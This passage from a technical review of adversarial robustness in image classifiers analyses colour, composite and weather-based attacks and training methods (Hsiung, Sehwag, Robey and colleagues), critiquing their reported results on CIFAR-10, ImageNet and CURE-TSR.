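The search tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts per image and stops at the first misclassification. The hue shift can take any value from the first trial, while the range for the saturation shift starts at zero and widens with each trial, so the search tends to find failures with natural-looking colours first. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which changes only the hue, succeeded on more than 14% of images. The pixel-robust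 network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. When Hosseini and Poovendran added randomly recoloured images to the training data, VGG16's accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%, but its accuracy on unmodified images fell to 89.9%.

These figures describe a very large nuisance set. By the last trials, the saturation shift can turn a picture grey or make it garish, and adding to the saturation also tints pixels that were grey. Turning the hue changes the pattern of light and dark even when the value stays fixed, because colours with the same value can differ in apparent brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have value 1, for example, but the blue looks much darker.

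Recolouring an image is unlikely to change its correct label on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, but it could on ImageNet, which has classes such as lemon, orange and Granny Smith apple. Only people can determine whether a recoloured picture still shows the same thing. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for having people evaluate such images. Its experiments include Hosseini and Poovendran's attack and use online participants screened for colour blindness.

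### Formulas, ranges and clipping

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023) added brightness and contrast and narrowed the saturation range. In their formulas, x is a red, green or blue level between 0 and 1, and hue runs from 0 to 2π.

| Change | Formula | Range of δ | No change at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | hue + δ | −π to π | 0 |
| Saturation | clip(saturation × δ) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |
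| Brightness | clip(x + δ) | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Contrast | clip(x × δ) | 0.7 to 1.3 | 1 |

Multiplying the saturation leaves grey pixels grey. The contrast formula scales the levels around black rather than the picture's average, so a factor above 1 also makes the picture lighter, which overlaps with the brightness change.

The paper's formula for hue clips values at 2π. Under this formula, a shift of half the colour wheel would turn every hue in the upper half red. An earlier workshop version, *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), wraps the hue around instead, so the clip is probably a mistake.

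Clipping elsewhere is deliberate, because a screen or an image file cannot hold levels outside the range, but it destroys information. A contrast factor of 1.3 sends every level above 0.77 to 1, erasing any detail in a white cloud. Without clipping, as in the two-pixel example, a preprocessing step could undo any mixture of contrast and brightness by subtracting the picture's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but no such step can recover levels that clipping has merged. Clipped pixels also stop responding to small changes in δ, so they contribute nothing to the gradient that an inner search follows.

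### Why the order matters

Take a pixel at 0.5, a contrast factor of 1.3 and a brightness shift of 0.2. If contrast comes first, the pixel ends at 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85. If brightness comes first, it ends at (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91. In general, with factor a and shift b, the two orders give

contrast first: ax + b

brightness first: a(x + b) = ax + ab

Applying brightness first is therefore the same as applying contrast first with a shift of ab, here 0.26, which is outside the permitted range. For darkening, applying contrast first can make the pixel darker. With a = 0.7 and b = −0.2, the same pixel ends at 0.15 if contrast comes first and at 0.21 if brightness does. Each order can produce images that the other can't, so an adversary who may choose the order has a larger nuisance set than one restricted to a fixed order.

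Clipping between the two operations adds to the difference. If the adversary multiplies by 1.3 and then subtracts 0.2, every level above 0.77 ends at 0.8. In the reverse order, only levels above 0.97 are clipped to 1.

Without clipping, contrast and brightness are the only pair among the four changes whose order matters. Adding rotation can create another such pair, rotation and brightness. If rotation fills the empty corners with black, a brightness shift turns them grey only when it comes after the rotation. Order also matters for pixel noise, since a contrast factor of 1.3 turns earlier noise of 8/255 into 10.4/255. Five changes can be applied in 120 orders and six in 720.

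### The composite attack

Hsiung and colleagues chain up to six changes: the four in the table, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and pixel noise in the maximum norm (8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet). Their search works as follows:

1. Pick a starting order, and draw a random starting value for each parameter from its own interval.
2. Apply the first change and run projected gradient ascent on its parameter alone, with steps of a fixed length.
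3. Pass the resulting image to the next change, search that parameter in the same way, and continue to the end of the chain.
4. Choose a new order and repeat, up to five times. Stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

Each parameter needs its own step length because their units differ. With ten steps, each step is one eighth of the interval's width, which is 0.05 for brightness, 2.5 degrees for rotation and 45 degrees of the colour wheel for hue.

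The order of the changes is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the program searches for it using a table of weights. Each row stands for a position in the chain, each column for a change, and all rows and columns sum to 1. At each position, the program applies every change to the current image and averages the results using that row's weights. The loss on the final blended image varies smoothly with the weights. The program adds the gradient of that loss to the weights, takes exponentials, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until they again sum to about 1. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs, converts the table into a single order.

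Searching for the order of the changes makes the attack clearly stronger. Under the five changes without pixel noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 59.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random orders and 44.2% when the program searched for the order. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* also reports ImageNet tests with just two changes, where an attack on a pixel-robust network succeeded on 58.2% of correctly classified images with contrast first and noise second, and on 48.8% in the reverse order. This makes sense because noise added last is fitted to the final image, while a contrast change can spoil noise added before it.

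The search is greedy because step 2 tunes each parameter to the image as it stands at that point, even though a different value might be worse for the network after the later changes. Updating all the parameters together succeeded on 30.9% of the CIFAR-10 images that the ordinary network classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for updating one parameter at a time. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint search is harder because it has more variables.

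They also found their gradient search stronger than a grid search over the five changes. This seems to be the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts, but a grid over five parameters has to be coarse. Five values for each parameter already give 3,125 points, while the gradient search needs 250 steps, with ten steps per parameter and five random restarts.

Even so, the attack probably misses many failures. Its success rate drops by about two points if it runs to the end instead of stopping at the first error, so it sometimes moves away from a harmful value it has already found. On hue alone, it succeeded on 14.4% of the images that the ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly. That is hardly more than Hosseini and Poovendran achieved against VGG16 with a single random hue shift, though the networks differ. The 2021 version of the attack reduced a pixel-robust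 ResNet-50 to 16.1% accuracy under all six changes, while the 2023 version reduced what appears to be the same network to 3.7% over the same ranges.

### Generalized adversarial training

Generalized adversarial training uses the composite attack as the inner search of min-max training. Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable, so they started with networks already trained against pixel noise and fine-tuned them on images with all six changes. The search takes seven gradient steps on each parameter and continues even after the network misclassifies the image. The changes are applied in the same order to every image in a batch, and that order is chosen either at random or by the order search.

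The table gives results for ResNet-50. "Five together" means hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, applied in an order found by search. "Noise alone" is the accuracy under a strong set of four pixel attacks.

| Training | Clean | Hue alone | Brightness alone | Contrast alone | Five together | Noise alone | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
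| CIFAR-10: pixel noise | 87.0% | 70.8% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10: composite, random order | 82.3% | 81.2% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 38.7% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10: composite, searched order | 82.1% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 66.6% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet: ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: pixel noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
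| ImageNet: composite, random order | 60.0% | 51.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

Training against pixel noise made the networks less accurate under every colour change, alone or combined. On a wider network, three other methods of training against pixel noise kept between 7.9% and 9.8% accuracy under the five changes, while ordinary training kept 29.9%.

Composite training helps a great deal against combined changes but much less against a single change. Ordinary networks classify more images correctly under brightness or contrast changes alone because they start from a much higher clean accuracy. The two kinds of training are nearly equal only for hue. Most of the loss in clean accuracy happened before the composite fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the pixel-robust network scored 62.4% on clean images, and the composite version lost only another 2.4 points. The comparison does not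 show how the method performs without the noise component, which would matter to someone who expects colour changes but no pixel noise.

The fine-tuning also reduced protection against noise from 49.2% to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 with random orders. Searching for the order during training recovered about three points, but training took 28 hours instead of 16 on eight graphics processors. For ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders, and training still took about three days on 64 processors.

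Colour matters less for house numbers, and composite training lowers clean accuracy less on them. On SVHN, a set of digits cut from street photographs, a wider network with composite training, in which the order of the changes was chosen by search, scored 93.6% on clean images and 83.7% under the five changes. Ordinary training gave 95.4% and 68.7%.

To test whether the inner search helped, Hsiung and colleagues also made a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set with random changes in random orders and ran pixel-noise training on it. Their best network kept 47.5% accuracy under the five changes and 9.8% under all six. Composite training with random orders kept 67.8% and 20.1% on the same wide design. The comparison gives the search an advantage, because they generated the random changes before training instead of drawing new ones for each pass through the data.

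Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the ten leading CIFAR-10 models of RobustBench by robustness to composite attacks and compared this ranking with the one under pixel noise. The rank correlation was 0.36 when the attacks were combined in random order and 0.38 when the order was searched. They conclude that tests with pixel noise alone are incomplete. But the rankings from the two versions of the composite attack correlated even less with each other (0.16), so with ten models the rankings may mostly reflect chance.

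### Safe against each change, unsafe against all

Suppose a classifier's margin on an image is 0.3, each of four changes can lower it by up to 0.1, and these reductions add. The classifier withstands any one change but fails when all four are combined, because the margin falls to −0.1. Testing the changes one at a time covers only the axes of the nuisance set and misses its corners, where several parameters are at their extremes and the image is further from the original.

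Images often withstand each change alone but fail under the combination. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the single attacks succeeded on these shares of correctly classified images: hue 14.4%, saturation 1.4%, rotation 8.0%, brightness 3.3% and contrast 1.6%. Even if no image appeared in two of these groups, they would cover only 28.7% of the images, whereas the composite attack succeeded on 53.6%. At least 24.9% therefore failed only under the combination, though the searches may have missed some successful single attacks. For the network with composite training and random orders, the same subtraction gives at least 4.5%.

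Adding the changes one by one on ImageNet gives similar results. The ordinary network's accuracy falls from 50.9% with hue alone to 45.8% with saturation added, then to 33.4% with rotation, 25.8% with brightness and 21.1% with contrast. The accuracy of the network with composite training falls less, from 51.0% to 38.9%.

With this many parameters, "epsilon" becomes a list: a whole turn of the colour wheel, saturation and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.3, rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction, brightness shifts of up to 0.2, and noise of up to 8/255. The list must also include the orders in which the changes may be applied. A single scale for all the intervals would depend on their initial widths, and hue cannot grow because it already covers the full circle. If one network is more robust to contrast changes and another to rotation, widening one interval can reverse their ranking,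 so robust accuracies for combined changes are comparable only when the whole list is the same.

### Twenty-four transformations

Composite training covers six known changes. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021) studied what happens with changes left out of training. They used 24 transformations in five groups: eight geometric, six kinds of random noise, five kinds of blur, two photometric (brightness, and a combination of gamma and contrast) and three imitations of weather (snow, clouds and fog). Gradient search had very limited success, which they attribute to uneven loss surfaces, so they attacked with worst-of-50, applying one transformation at a time.

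An ImageNet ResNet-50 trained without augmentation scored 68.4% on clean images and 21.4% on average over the 24 attacks. Coarse noise, which alters whole blocks of the picture, did the most damage, reducing accuracy to as little as 0.1%. Clouds, fog and changes of perspective were also among the worst, and remained difficult for networks trained to resist them.

Sehwag and colleagues trained with random augmentation, using a single draw per image, which they call single-step data augmentation. Training a separate network against each transformation raised ImageNet accuracy under the matching attack by 26.7 to 37.7 points, depending on the transformation group. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average gain was 42.6 points, and single-step augmentation gave about the same robust accuracy as worst-of-10 training with a sixth of the computation.

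Engstrom and colleagues had found a clear advantage for worst-of-10 with rotations and shifts on the full ImageNet. The direct comparison by Sehwag and colleagues used a smaller network and only ten classes, which probably leaves more room between the classes and fewer errors for a search to find. This comparison is weak evidence that the inner search is unnecessary in general.

Robustness carried over within a group but hardly at all between groups. The table shows the average change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, under attacks the network had not trained on.

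| Trained on one transformation from | Other attacks in the same group | Photometric attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +10 | −2 |
| Noise | +6 | −4 |
| Blur | +8 | −6 |
| Photometric | +20 | +20 |
| Weather | +9 | −3 |

The photometric group's large gain is unsurprising because the group has only two members, which are closely related. Training on either one left accuracy under the other four groups unchanged. Averaged over all pairs of different groups, accuracy changed by −0.25 points on ImageNet and +2.3 points on the ten-class subset.

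Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar divide with newer attacks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered by half-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in colours absent from training.

If robustness to one transformation does not carry over to others, one remedy is to train on all of them. Sehwag and colleagues did this by drawing one of the 24 transformations at random for each image at each step. Average accuracy under attack rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. The 50.0% is an average over separate attacks. The share of images classified correctly under all 24 can be no higher than the accuracy under the worst one, and chaining several transformations could lower accuracy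 further.

Larger models trained on more data offer another route. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on changes that included random shifts of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, each applied alone. On average across these shifts and five other kinds of change, such as corruptions and artistic styles, alterations overturned 10.3% of the correct predictions made by the best model, the largest DINOv2, and close to 50% of those made by ResNet-50. In their fit, a model ten times larger had 12.5 percentage points fewer predictions overturned, while ten times more data made a difference of only 0.5 points after adjusting for model size. The colour shifts were drawn at random, so these results are weak evidence of how the models handle the worst combination.

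### Can one network resist both noise and colour changes?

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) suggests why composite training lost some robustness to pixel noise. The explanation uses g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Small noise of size ε raises the loss by at most about ε times the length of g, so resisting noise requires a short g. Small colour changes move the image in only a few directions, and resisting them requires g to be at right angles to those directions. To tell the classes apart, the model also needs g · u ≥ C for some direction u that matters for the task.

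In the Euclidean norm, the shortest g that meets the last condition has length C/‖u‖. If g must also be at right angles to the colour directions, the shortest length becomes C/(‖u‖ sin θ), where θ is the angle between u and the space of colour directions. When θ is 30 degrees, the minimum length and the smallest possible sensitivity to noise both double. The conflict disappears only when colour is irrelevant to the task and θ is 90 degrees. The argument covers only small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, and the proof does not cover the maximum norm, which the experiments use.

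Those experiments still show a sharp conflict. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues trained networks against both noise of 8/255 and ACE, an attack that shifts colours across the whole picture. Of two existing methods, RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under noise but 2.9% under ACE, while MNG kept 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under ACE. Sehwag and colleagues had found much less conflict. When they added pixel noise to their 24 transformations, accuracy under the other attacks fell by only one to five points. However, their task was far easier, with ten classes and noise results reported at 2/255.

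Xie and colleagues' own method splits part of the network into six branches to avoid a single compromise across attacks. Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail, while colour attacks alter broad areas, so a small classifier can guess the kind of attack and choose a branch. The network kept 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under ACE, which is more balanced but still about half the noise robustness of RAMP. The evaluation applied one attack at a time, and its colour attacks used the same ten-step search as in training. An image with both a colour shift and pixel noise would be a harder test, because the network has to send it to one branch.

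## Snow, rain and haze: training with a learned weather model

No formula can add falling snow to a picture of a traffic sign, so Robey and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. The network then stays fixed and serves as the transformation model G in min-max training. Training the network takes two sets of pictures, one clear and one snowy. The pictures don't need to be labeled or paired, so nobody has to photograph the same scene in both kinds of weather.

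### Learning snow from unpaired pictures

Call the clear pictures domain A and the snowy ones domain B, with distributions P_A and P_B. The generator G takes a clear picture x and a random code δ and returns a snowy picture. Taken together, its pictures should be distributed like the real ones in B:

minimise over G: d( distribution of G(x, δ), P_B ), with x drawn from P_A and δ drawn at random

Here d is some measure of the distance between two distributions. The code specifies details that the clear picture does not determine, such as how much snow there is and where the flakes are.

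Robey and colleagues used a 2018 design called MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation). For each domain, it has an encoder, which splits a picture into a content code and a style code, and a decoder, which builds a picture from the two codes. The content code should hold what both domains share, such as the shape and symbol of a sign. The style code should hold the rest, including the weather. To add snow to a clear picture, the program

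1. encodes the picture and keeps only its content code,
2. draws a new style code for the snowy domain from a normal distribution,
3. passes both codes to the decoder for snowy pictures.

The new style code is the nuisance parameter δ. Four losses shape the encoders and decoders:

- The image loss compares each picture with its reconstruction from its own two codes. It has a weight of 10, and the other losses have a weight of 1.
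- The content loss encodes the generated snowy picture again and compares the new content code with the original one. It penalises a generator that changes the sign while adding the snow.
- The style loss makes the same comparison for the style code. Without it, the generator could ignore δ and put the same snow on every picture.
- The adversarial loss comes from two further networks, the discriminators, which learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator lowers this loss by fooling them.

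The discriminators are trained to move the adversarial loss in the opposite direction from the encoders and decoders, so learning G is itself a min-max problem. G's training ends before the classifier's begins.

None of these losses uses labels, and matching the two distributions can change the class an image shows. Suppose half of the clear pictures show stop signs but only a quarter of the snowy ones do. A generator that preserved every sign would produce too many snowy stop signs, so to match the snowy set exactly, it would have to turn some of them into other signs. The content loss discourages this, but it compares codes that the network learned without labels, so it can't guarantee that the class is preserved. The two sets of pictures should therefore contain roughly the same mix of classes.

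### The set of codes

To train the classifier, Robey and colleagues let each entry of δ range from −1 to 1, using two entries for small pictures such as house numbers and eight for larger ones. This range excludes many of the codes that the generator was trained on. A code of eight independent standard normal values falls entirely within it only 4.7% of the time, and a code of two values 47% of the time. The classifier's training may therefore leave out some of the weather that the generator can produce.

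Unlike a rotation, a learned weather model also has no neutral setting. Rotating a picture by zero degrees leaves it unchanged, but the MUNIT decoder produces a picture in the style of domain B from every code. A network trained only on the decoder's output would get no clear pictures in training. All three training algorithms add the loss on the original picture, multiplied by a weight λ, which Robey and colleagues set to 1.

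### Three ways to choose the code

Model-based data augmentation (MDA) does not search. It draws k codes for each picture, generates k altered pictures and trains on all of them. The outer step lowers

ℓ(G(x, δ₁), y; w) + … + ℓ(G(x, δₖ), y; w) + λ ℓ(x, y; w)

This is random augmentation with a learned G. Most experiments used k = 3, which gives the altered pictures three times the weight of the original.

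Model-based robust training (MRT) is worst-of-k with a learned G. It also draws k codes, usually ten, but trains only on those with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k steps of projected gradient ascent on the code, starting from zeros. This requires a differentiable G, which a neural network provides. The outer step for both methods lowers

ℓ(G(x, δ⋆), y; w) + λ ℓ(x, y; w)

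where δ⋆ is the code that the search returned.

The printed algorithm for MRT weakens its search by selecting codes for the whole batch at once, whereas the min-max objective requires the worst code for each picture. In each of the k rounds, the algorithm draws one code per picture and adds up the losses across the batch. It then keeps all the codes from the round with the highest total.

Suppose a batch has two pictures and the search runs for two rounds. The losses are 0.2 and 1.5 in the first round, and 1.0 and 0.4 in the second. Choosing the higher loss separately for each picture gives 1.0 and 1.5. The printed algorithm instead compares the totals, 1.7 and 1.4, and keeps the first round's codes for both pictures, including the easy code that gives the first picture a loss of 0.2.

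The difference grows with the batch size. Suppose the losses of each picture under random codes are independent and normally distributed. The highest of ten draws for one picture is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The total over 64 pictures, the batch size for the smaller data sets, has a standard deviation eight times that of a single picture. The highest of ten totals is therefore on average 1.54 × 8 = 12.3 single-picture standard deviations above its mean, or 0.19 per picture. Taking the worse of two draws for each picture would raise the loss by 0.56 standard deviations per picture. Real losses are not normal, but averaging over the batch weakens the search in the same way.

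The paper's explanatory text describes choosing a code for each picture, so it is unclear which version produced the results. If it was the printed pseudocode, MRT was close to random augmentation but generated ten times as many pictures. MAT does not have this problem even though its pseudocode also adds up the losses, because the gradient with respect to one picture's code depends only on that picture's loss.

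### Learning from light snow, testing in heavy snow

CURE-TSR (Challenging Unreal and Real Environments for Traffic Sign Recognition) contains about 2.2 million pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes. It covers 12 kinds of difficult condition, including snow, rain and haze, each at five levels of severity. Level 0 pictures have no added difficulty.

Robey and colleagues tested whether pictures of mild weather can prepare a network for severe weather. They trained a separate generator for each condition on unlabelled pictures from levels 0 and 2, then trained a small convolutional network with MRT on labelled pictures from level 0. For comparison, they trained ordinary and pixel-robust networks on labelled pictures from both levels, so these networks had labels for mild weather that MRT lacked. The table gives the accuracy at level 5.

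| Condition | Ordinary training | Pixel-noise training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT's advantage was much smaller at level 3. It scored 88.0% in snow, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training, and 83.9% in haze, compared with 83.8% for pixel-noise training. The learned model helped most where the test pictures differed most from the labelled ones.

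This is the strongest experiment in the paper because the comparison networks had better data. However, it does not show that searching for hard codes caused the improvement, since a generator can produce endless versions of each clear picture, and that variety may help by itself. Including MDA in this comparison would have separated the two effects.

A second set of experiments did compare all three algorithms. The generator learned from unlabelled pictures of the same condition as the test pictures, but not from the test pictures themselves. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

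| Data and change | Ordinary | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, low to high brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, low to high brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
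| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |

MDA and MRT differ by at most 2.5 points, as one would expect if MRT had used the printed selection rule. MAT ranges from 14 points above MRT to 19 points below it. Robey and colleagues conclude that the sampling methods are generally more robust, but MAT has the highest score in three of these seven rows.

These figures are all corruption accuracies, not robust accuracies over Δ. The paper reports no test that searches the codes for the worst version of each test picture, so it is unknown how well any of the three algorithms solves the min-max problem that motivates them.

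Some of the "natural" variation in these experiments is artificial. The brightness and contrast experiments use real photographs, which Robey and colleagues sorted by simple pixel statistics. In SVHN, for example, a "low brightness" picture has a mean pixel value below 60 and a "high brightness" one a mean above 180. But the snow, rain and haze in CURE-TSR and the weather in ImageNet-C are artificial effects, so the generators learned to imitate synthetic weather.

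### More steps, lower accuracy

Accuracy should rise with k in MRT and MAT if finding harder codes improves the classifier. Robey and colleagues varied k on the SVHN brightness change.

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

With k = 1, MRT is a single random draw, and the three algorithms are within a point of each other. MRT gains two points by k = 20 and then slips back. MAT loses more than six points when the number of gradient steps rises from one to five, partly recovers at 20 and falls again at 50.

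Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps let MAT find more challenging variation. That would improve accuracy on the worst code, but not necessarily on a fixed set of bright photographs, most of which are far from the worst code. They also suggest that sampling suits data with many different conditions because it shows the network more diverse examples. A search that leads many pictures to similar codes would reduce that diversity. Neither explanation accounts for the partial recovery at k = 20, and the table does not include the spread between repeated runs.

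These scores also differ, without explanation, from those in the preceding table, which the paper describes as covering the same change. MRT with k = 10 scores 70.9% there and 82.6% here, and MAT scores 52.2% and 75.7%. These gaps are larger than any difference between the algorithms in the table on k, so a difference of two or three points means little.

### How good the generator has to be

To test how the quality of G affects accuracy, Robey and colleagues saved a generator for SVHN contrast at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps. They then trained classifiers by MRT five times with each version. The version saved after 10 steps produced random noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Later versions kept the digit while changing its appearance, and accuracy on high-contrast photographs rose as the generator improved.

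This rules out the idea that any perturbation of the images would have worked equally well. It does not show how much of the benefit came from realism and how much from similarity to the test set, because the generator was learning to imitate the same domain the classifier was tested on.

Reusing a generator on other data separates the two somewhat better. Robey and colleagues trained a generator to turn the blue background of MNIST digits red, then applied it to K-MNIST, a set of Japanese characters in the same format. Although the generator had not been trained on these characters, MRT raised accuracy on red backgrounds from 47.9% to 89.1%.

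Snow transferred less well. Ordinary training scored 52.0% on snowy CURE-TSR signs. The best result from the three algorithms was 74.5% with a generator trained on CURE-TSR snow, but 62.2% with one that had learned snow from ImageNet and ImageNet-C, which is less than half the improvement. The two datasets differ in both their simulated snow and their underlying images, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. A network trained on one version of snow may therefore not handle another, including real snow.

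In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) applied MUNIT generators to domain generalization, where a network trains on data from several sources and then has to work on data from a new source. The data sets include medical and satellite images.

### Weak rivals on ImageNet-C

For larger photographs, Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten ImageNet classes and their counterparts in ImageNet-C. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 50 other classes and tested them on altered pictures of those classes. This shows again that a generator can work on objects it has not seen. The main comparison was with AugMix, a 2019 method that mixes several random image operations and, in its original form, penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same picture.

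| Alteration | Ordinary | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

In three of the five rows, AugMix scores below the 2% that guessing among 50 classes would give, although brightening a photograph hardly hides what it shows. Its top-five accuracy in these rows (the share of pictures whose correct label is among the five most likely ones) is between 5.2% and 8.3%, while guessing would give 10%. Robey and colleagues present this as a weakness of AugMix. A fault in the training run or in the numbering of the classes more likely explains it, especially as AugMix triples the ordinary network's accuracy in fog and beats MDA there.

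Ordinary training is therefore the only sound comparison in those rows, and MDA improves on it by 9 to 26 points. The table lists no accuracy on unaltered pictures for these 50-class networks. Robey and colleagues compare the low scores of ordinary training with the 80% or more that good networks reach on the full ImageNet test, but those networks were trained on all thousand classes.

ADDA, the adaptation method tested on traffic signs, is a similar case. It uses unlabelled pictures of the new condition to adjust a trained classifier. On CURE-TSR it scored 16.1% in snow, while ordinary training scored 52.0% without such pictures. Beating ADDA by nearly 60 points is therefore weak evidence for the learned weather model.

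### One code for two kinds of weather

A brightness model and a snow model can be chained to make bright, snowy pictures, even if no such pictures were available for training. Robey and colleagues define the combined model as

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

Both generators receive the same eight-entry δ, so the combined model can vary only eight entries, while two independent codes would have 16. It therefore covers a small part of the possible combinations.

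Sharing one code δ between two models limits which combinations of changes appear in training. Suppose δ is a single number that runs from light to heavy fog in one model and from a slight to a strong loss of contrast in the other. Training would then include light fog with a slight loss of contrast and heavy fog with a strong loss, but never heavy fog with a slight loss. With two learned models, chance determines which combinations occur, because each generator learned its own mapping from the code to image changes. Drawing a separate code for each model would remove the restriction and add almost no computation.

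Even with this restriction, MDA beat ordinary training on all five pairs of changes that Robey and colleagues tried. On house numbers with raised brightness and lowered contrast, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%. The gains were smaller on mildly altered ImageNet pictures, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.3% for brightness with snow and from 8.4% to 23.2% for reduced contrast with fog. These experiments used random draws, so they do not show how a network would perform on the worst pair of codes. They also kept the order of the two models fixed.

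### The algorithms on equal terms

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They used the snow and rain pictures of CURE-TSR, the same small classifier and a MUNIT generator, and averaged every result over five training runs. MDA drew one code per picture, while MRT drew ten and MAT took ten gradient steps. All three methods weighted altered and original pictures equally, so MDA no longer had the advantage of extra altered pictures.

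In snow at level 5, MDA scored 76.1%, MRT 76.2% and MAT 75.8%, while networks trained without a weather model scored about 55% to 65%. Searching for harder snow made no measurable difference. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe MRT as choosing among k codes for each example, so selection by batch cannot simply explain the tie between MDA and MRT.

Rain gave a less even result. The table shows the accuracy at level 5. "Severity" is the level of the rain generated during training.

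| Training | Severity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 57.9% |
| Pixel noise | none | 54.0% |
| AugMix | none | 29.7% |
| MDA | 5 | 59.2% |
| MRT | 5 | 59.5% |
| MAT | 5 | 62.8% |
| MDA | 2 | 66.1% |
| MAT | 2 | 70.2% |

With generated rain at severity 5, MDA was only 1.3 points better than ordinary training, which used no rain images. Most of the benefit of the learned rain model depended on choosing the lower severity.

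The comparison gives the weather models an advantage over networks trained without one, because their generators learned from pictures with rain and snow, while ordinary training, pixel-noise training and AugMix used no such pictures. Robey and colleagues had dealt with this by giving their comparison networks labelled pictures of mild weather, and their ordinary network then reached 66.9% in rain at level 5. That score is close to MDA's 66.1% at severity 2, although the two studies differ in too many details for a direct comparison.

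AugMix again did badly, scoring 28 points below ordinary training in rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its penalty for inconsistent predictions and trained it with the same summed loss as the other methods, so this is not a test of the published method. They also report that in their earlier work AugMix matched or beat the model-based methods in accuracy on simple changes of brightness and contrast, where a learned generator is less useful because a formula already describes the change.

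### Confidence in bad weather

A driver-assistance system that misreads a sign does less harm if it also reports low confidence. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. They used the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. A network that always reports 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

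In snow at severity 5, the calibration error was about 20% for the networks trained with a weather model and 30% to 32% for the others. In rain at the same severity, it was 20.6% for MAT and 54.6% for AugMix. Training with generated weather made the networks less overconfident, but an error of 20% in severe weather is still far too large to trust their stated confidence. In snow at severity 2, the error was only around 4%.

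### What the gradient search buys

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that MAT is the strongest method across all the conditions and that MDA comes close with much less computation. The first claim rests largely on a ranking score, the average over all tests of one divided by a method's rank. MAT at severity 5 comes first with 0.506. The score ignores the size of the differences between methods, so a method can come first by winning many tests by a fraction of a point.

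They also compared the best MDA and the best MAT networks at level 5 with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than run-to-run variation would explain.

| Comparison | MDA | MAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, accuracy | 76.1% | 75.8% | 0.650 |
| Snow, calibration error | about 20% | about 20% | 0.591 |
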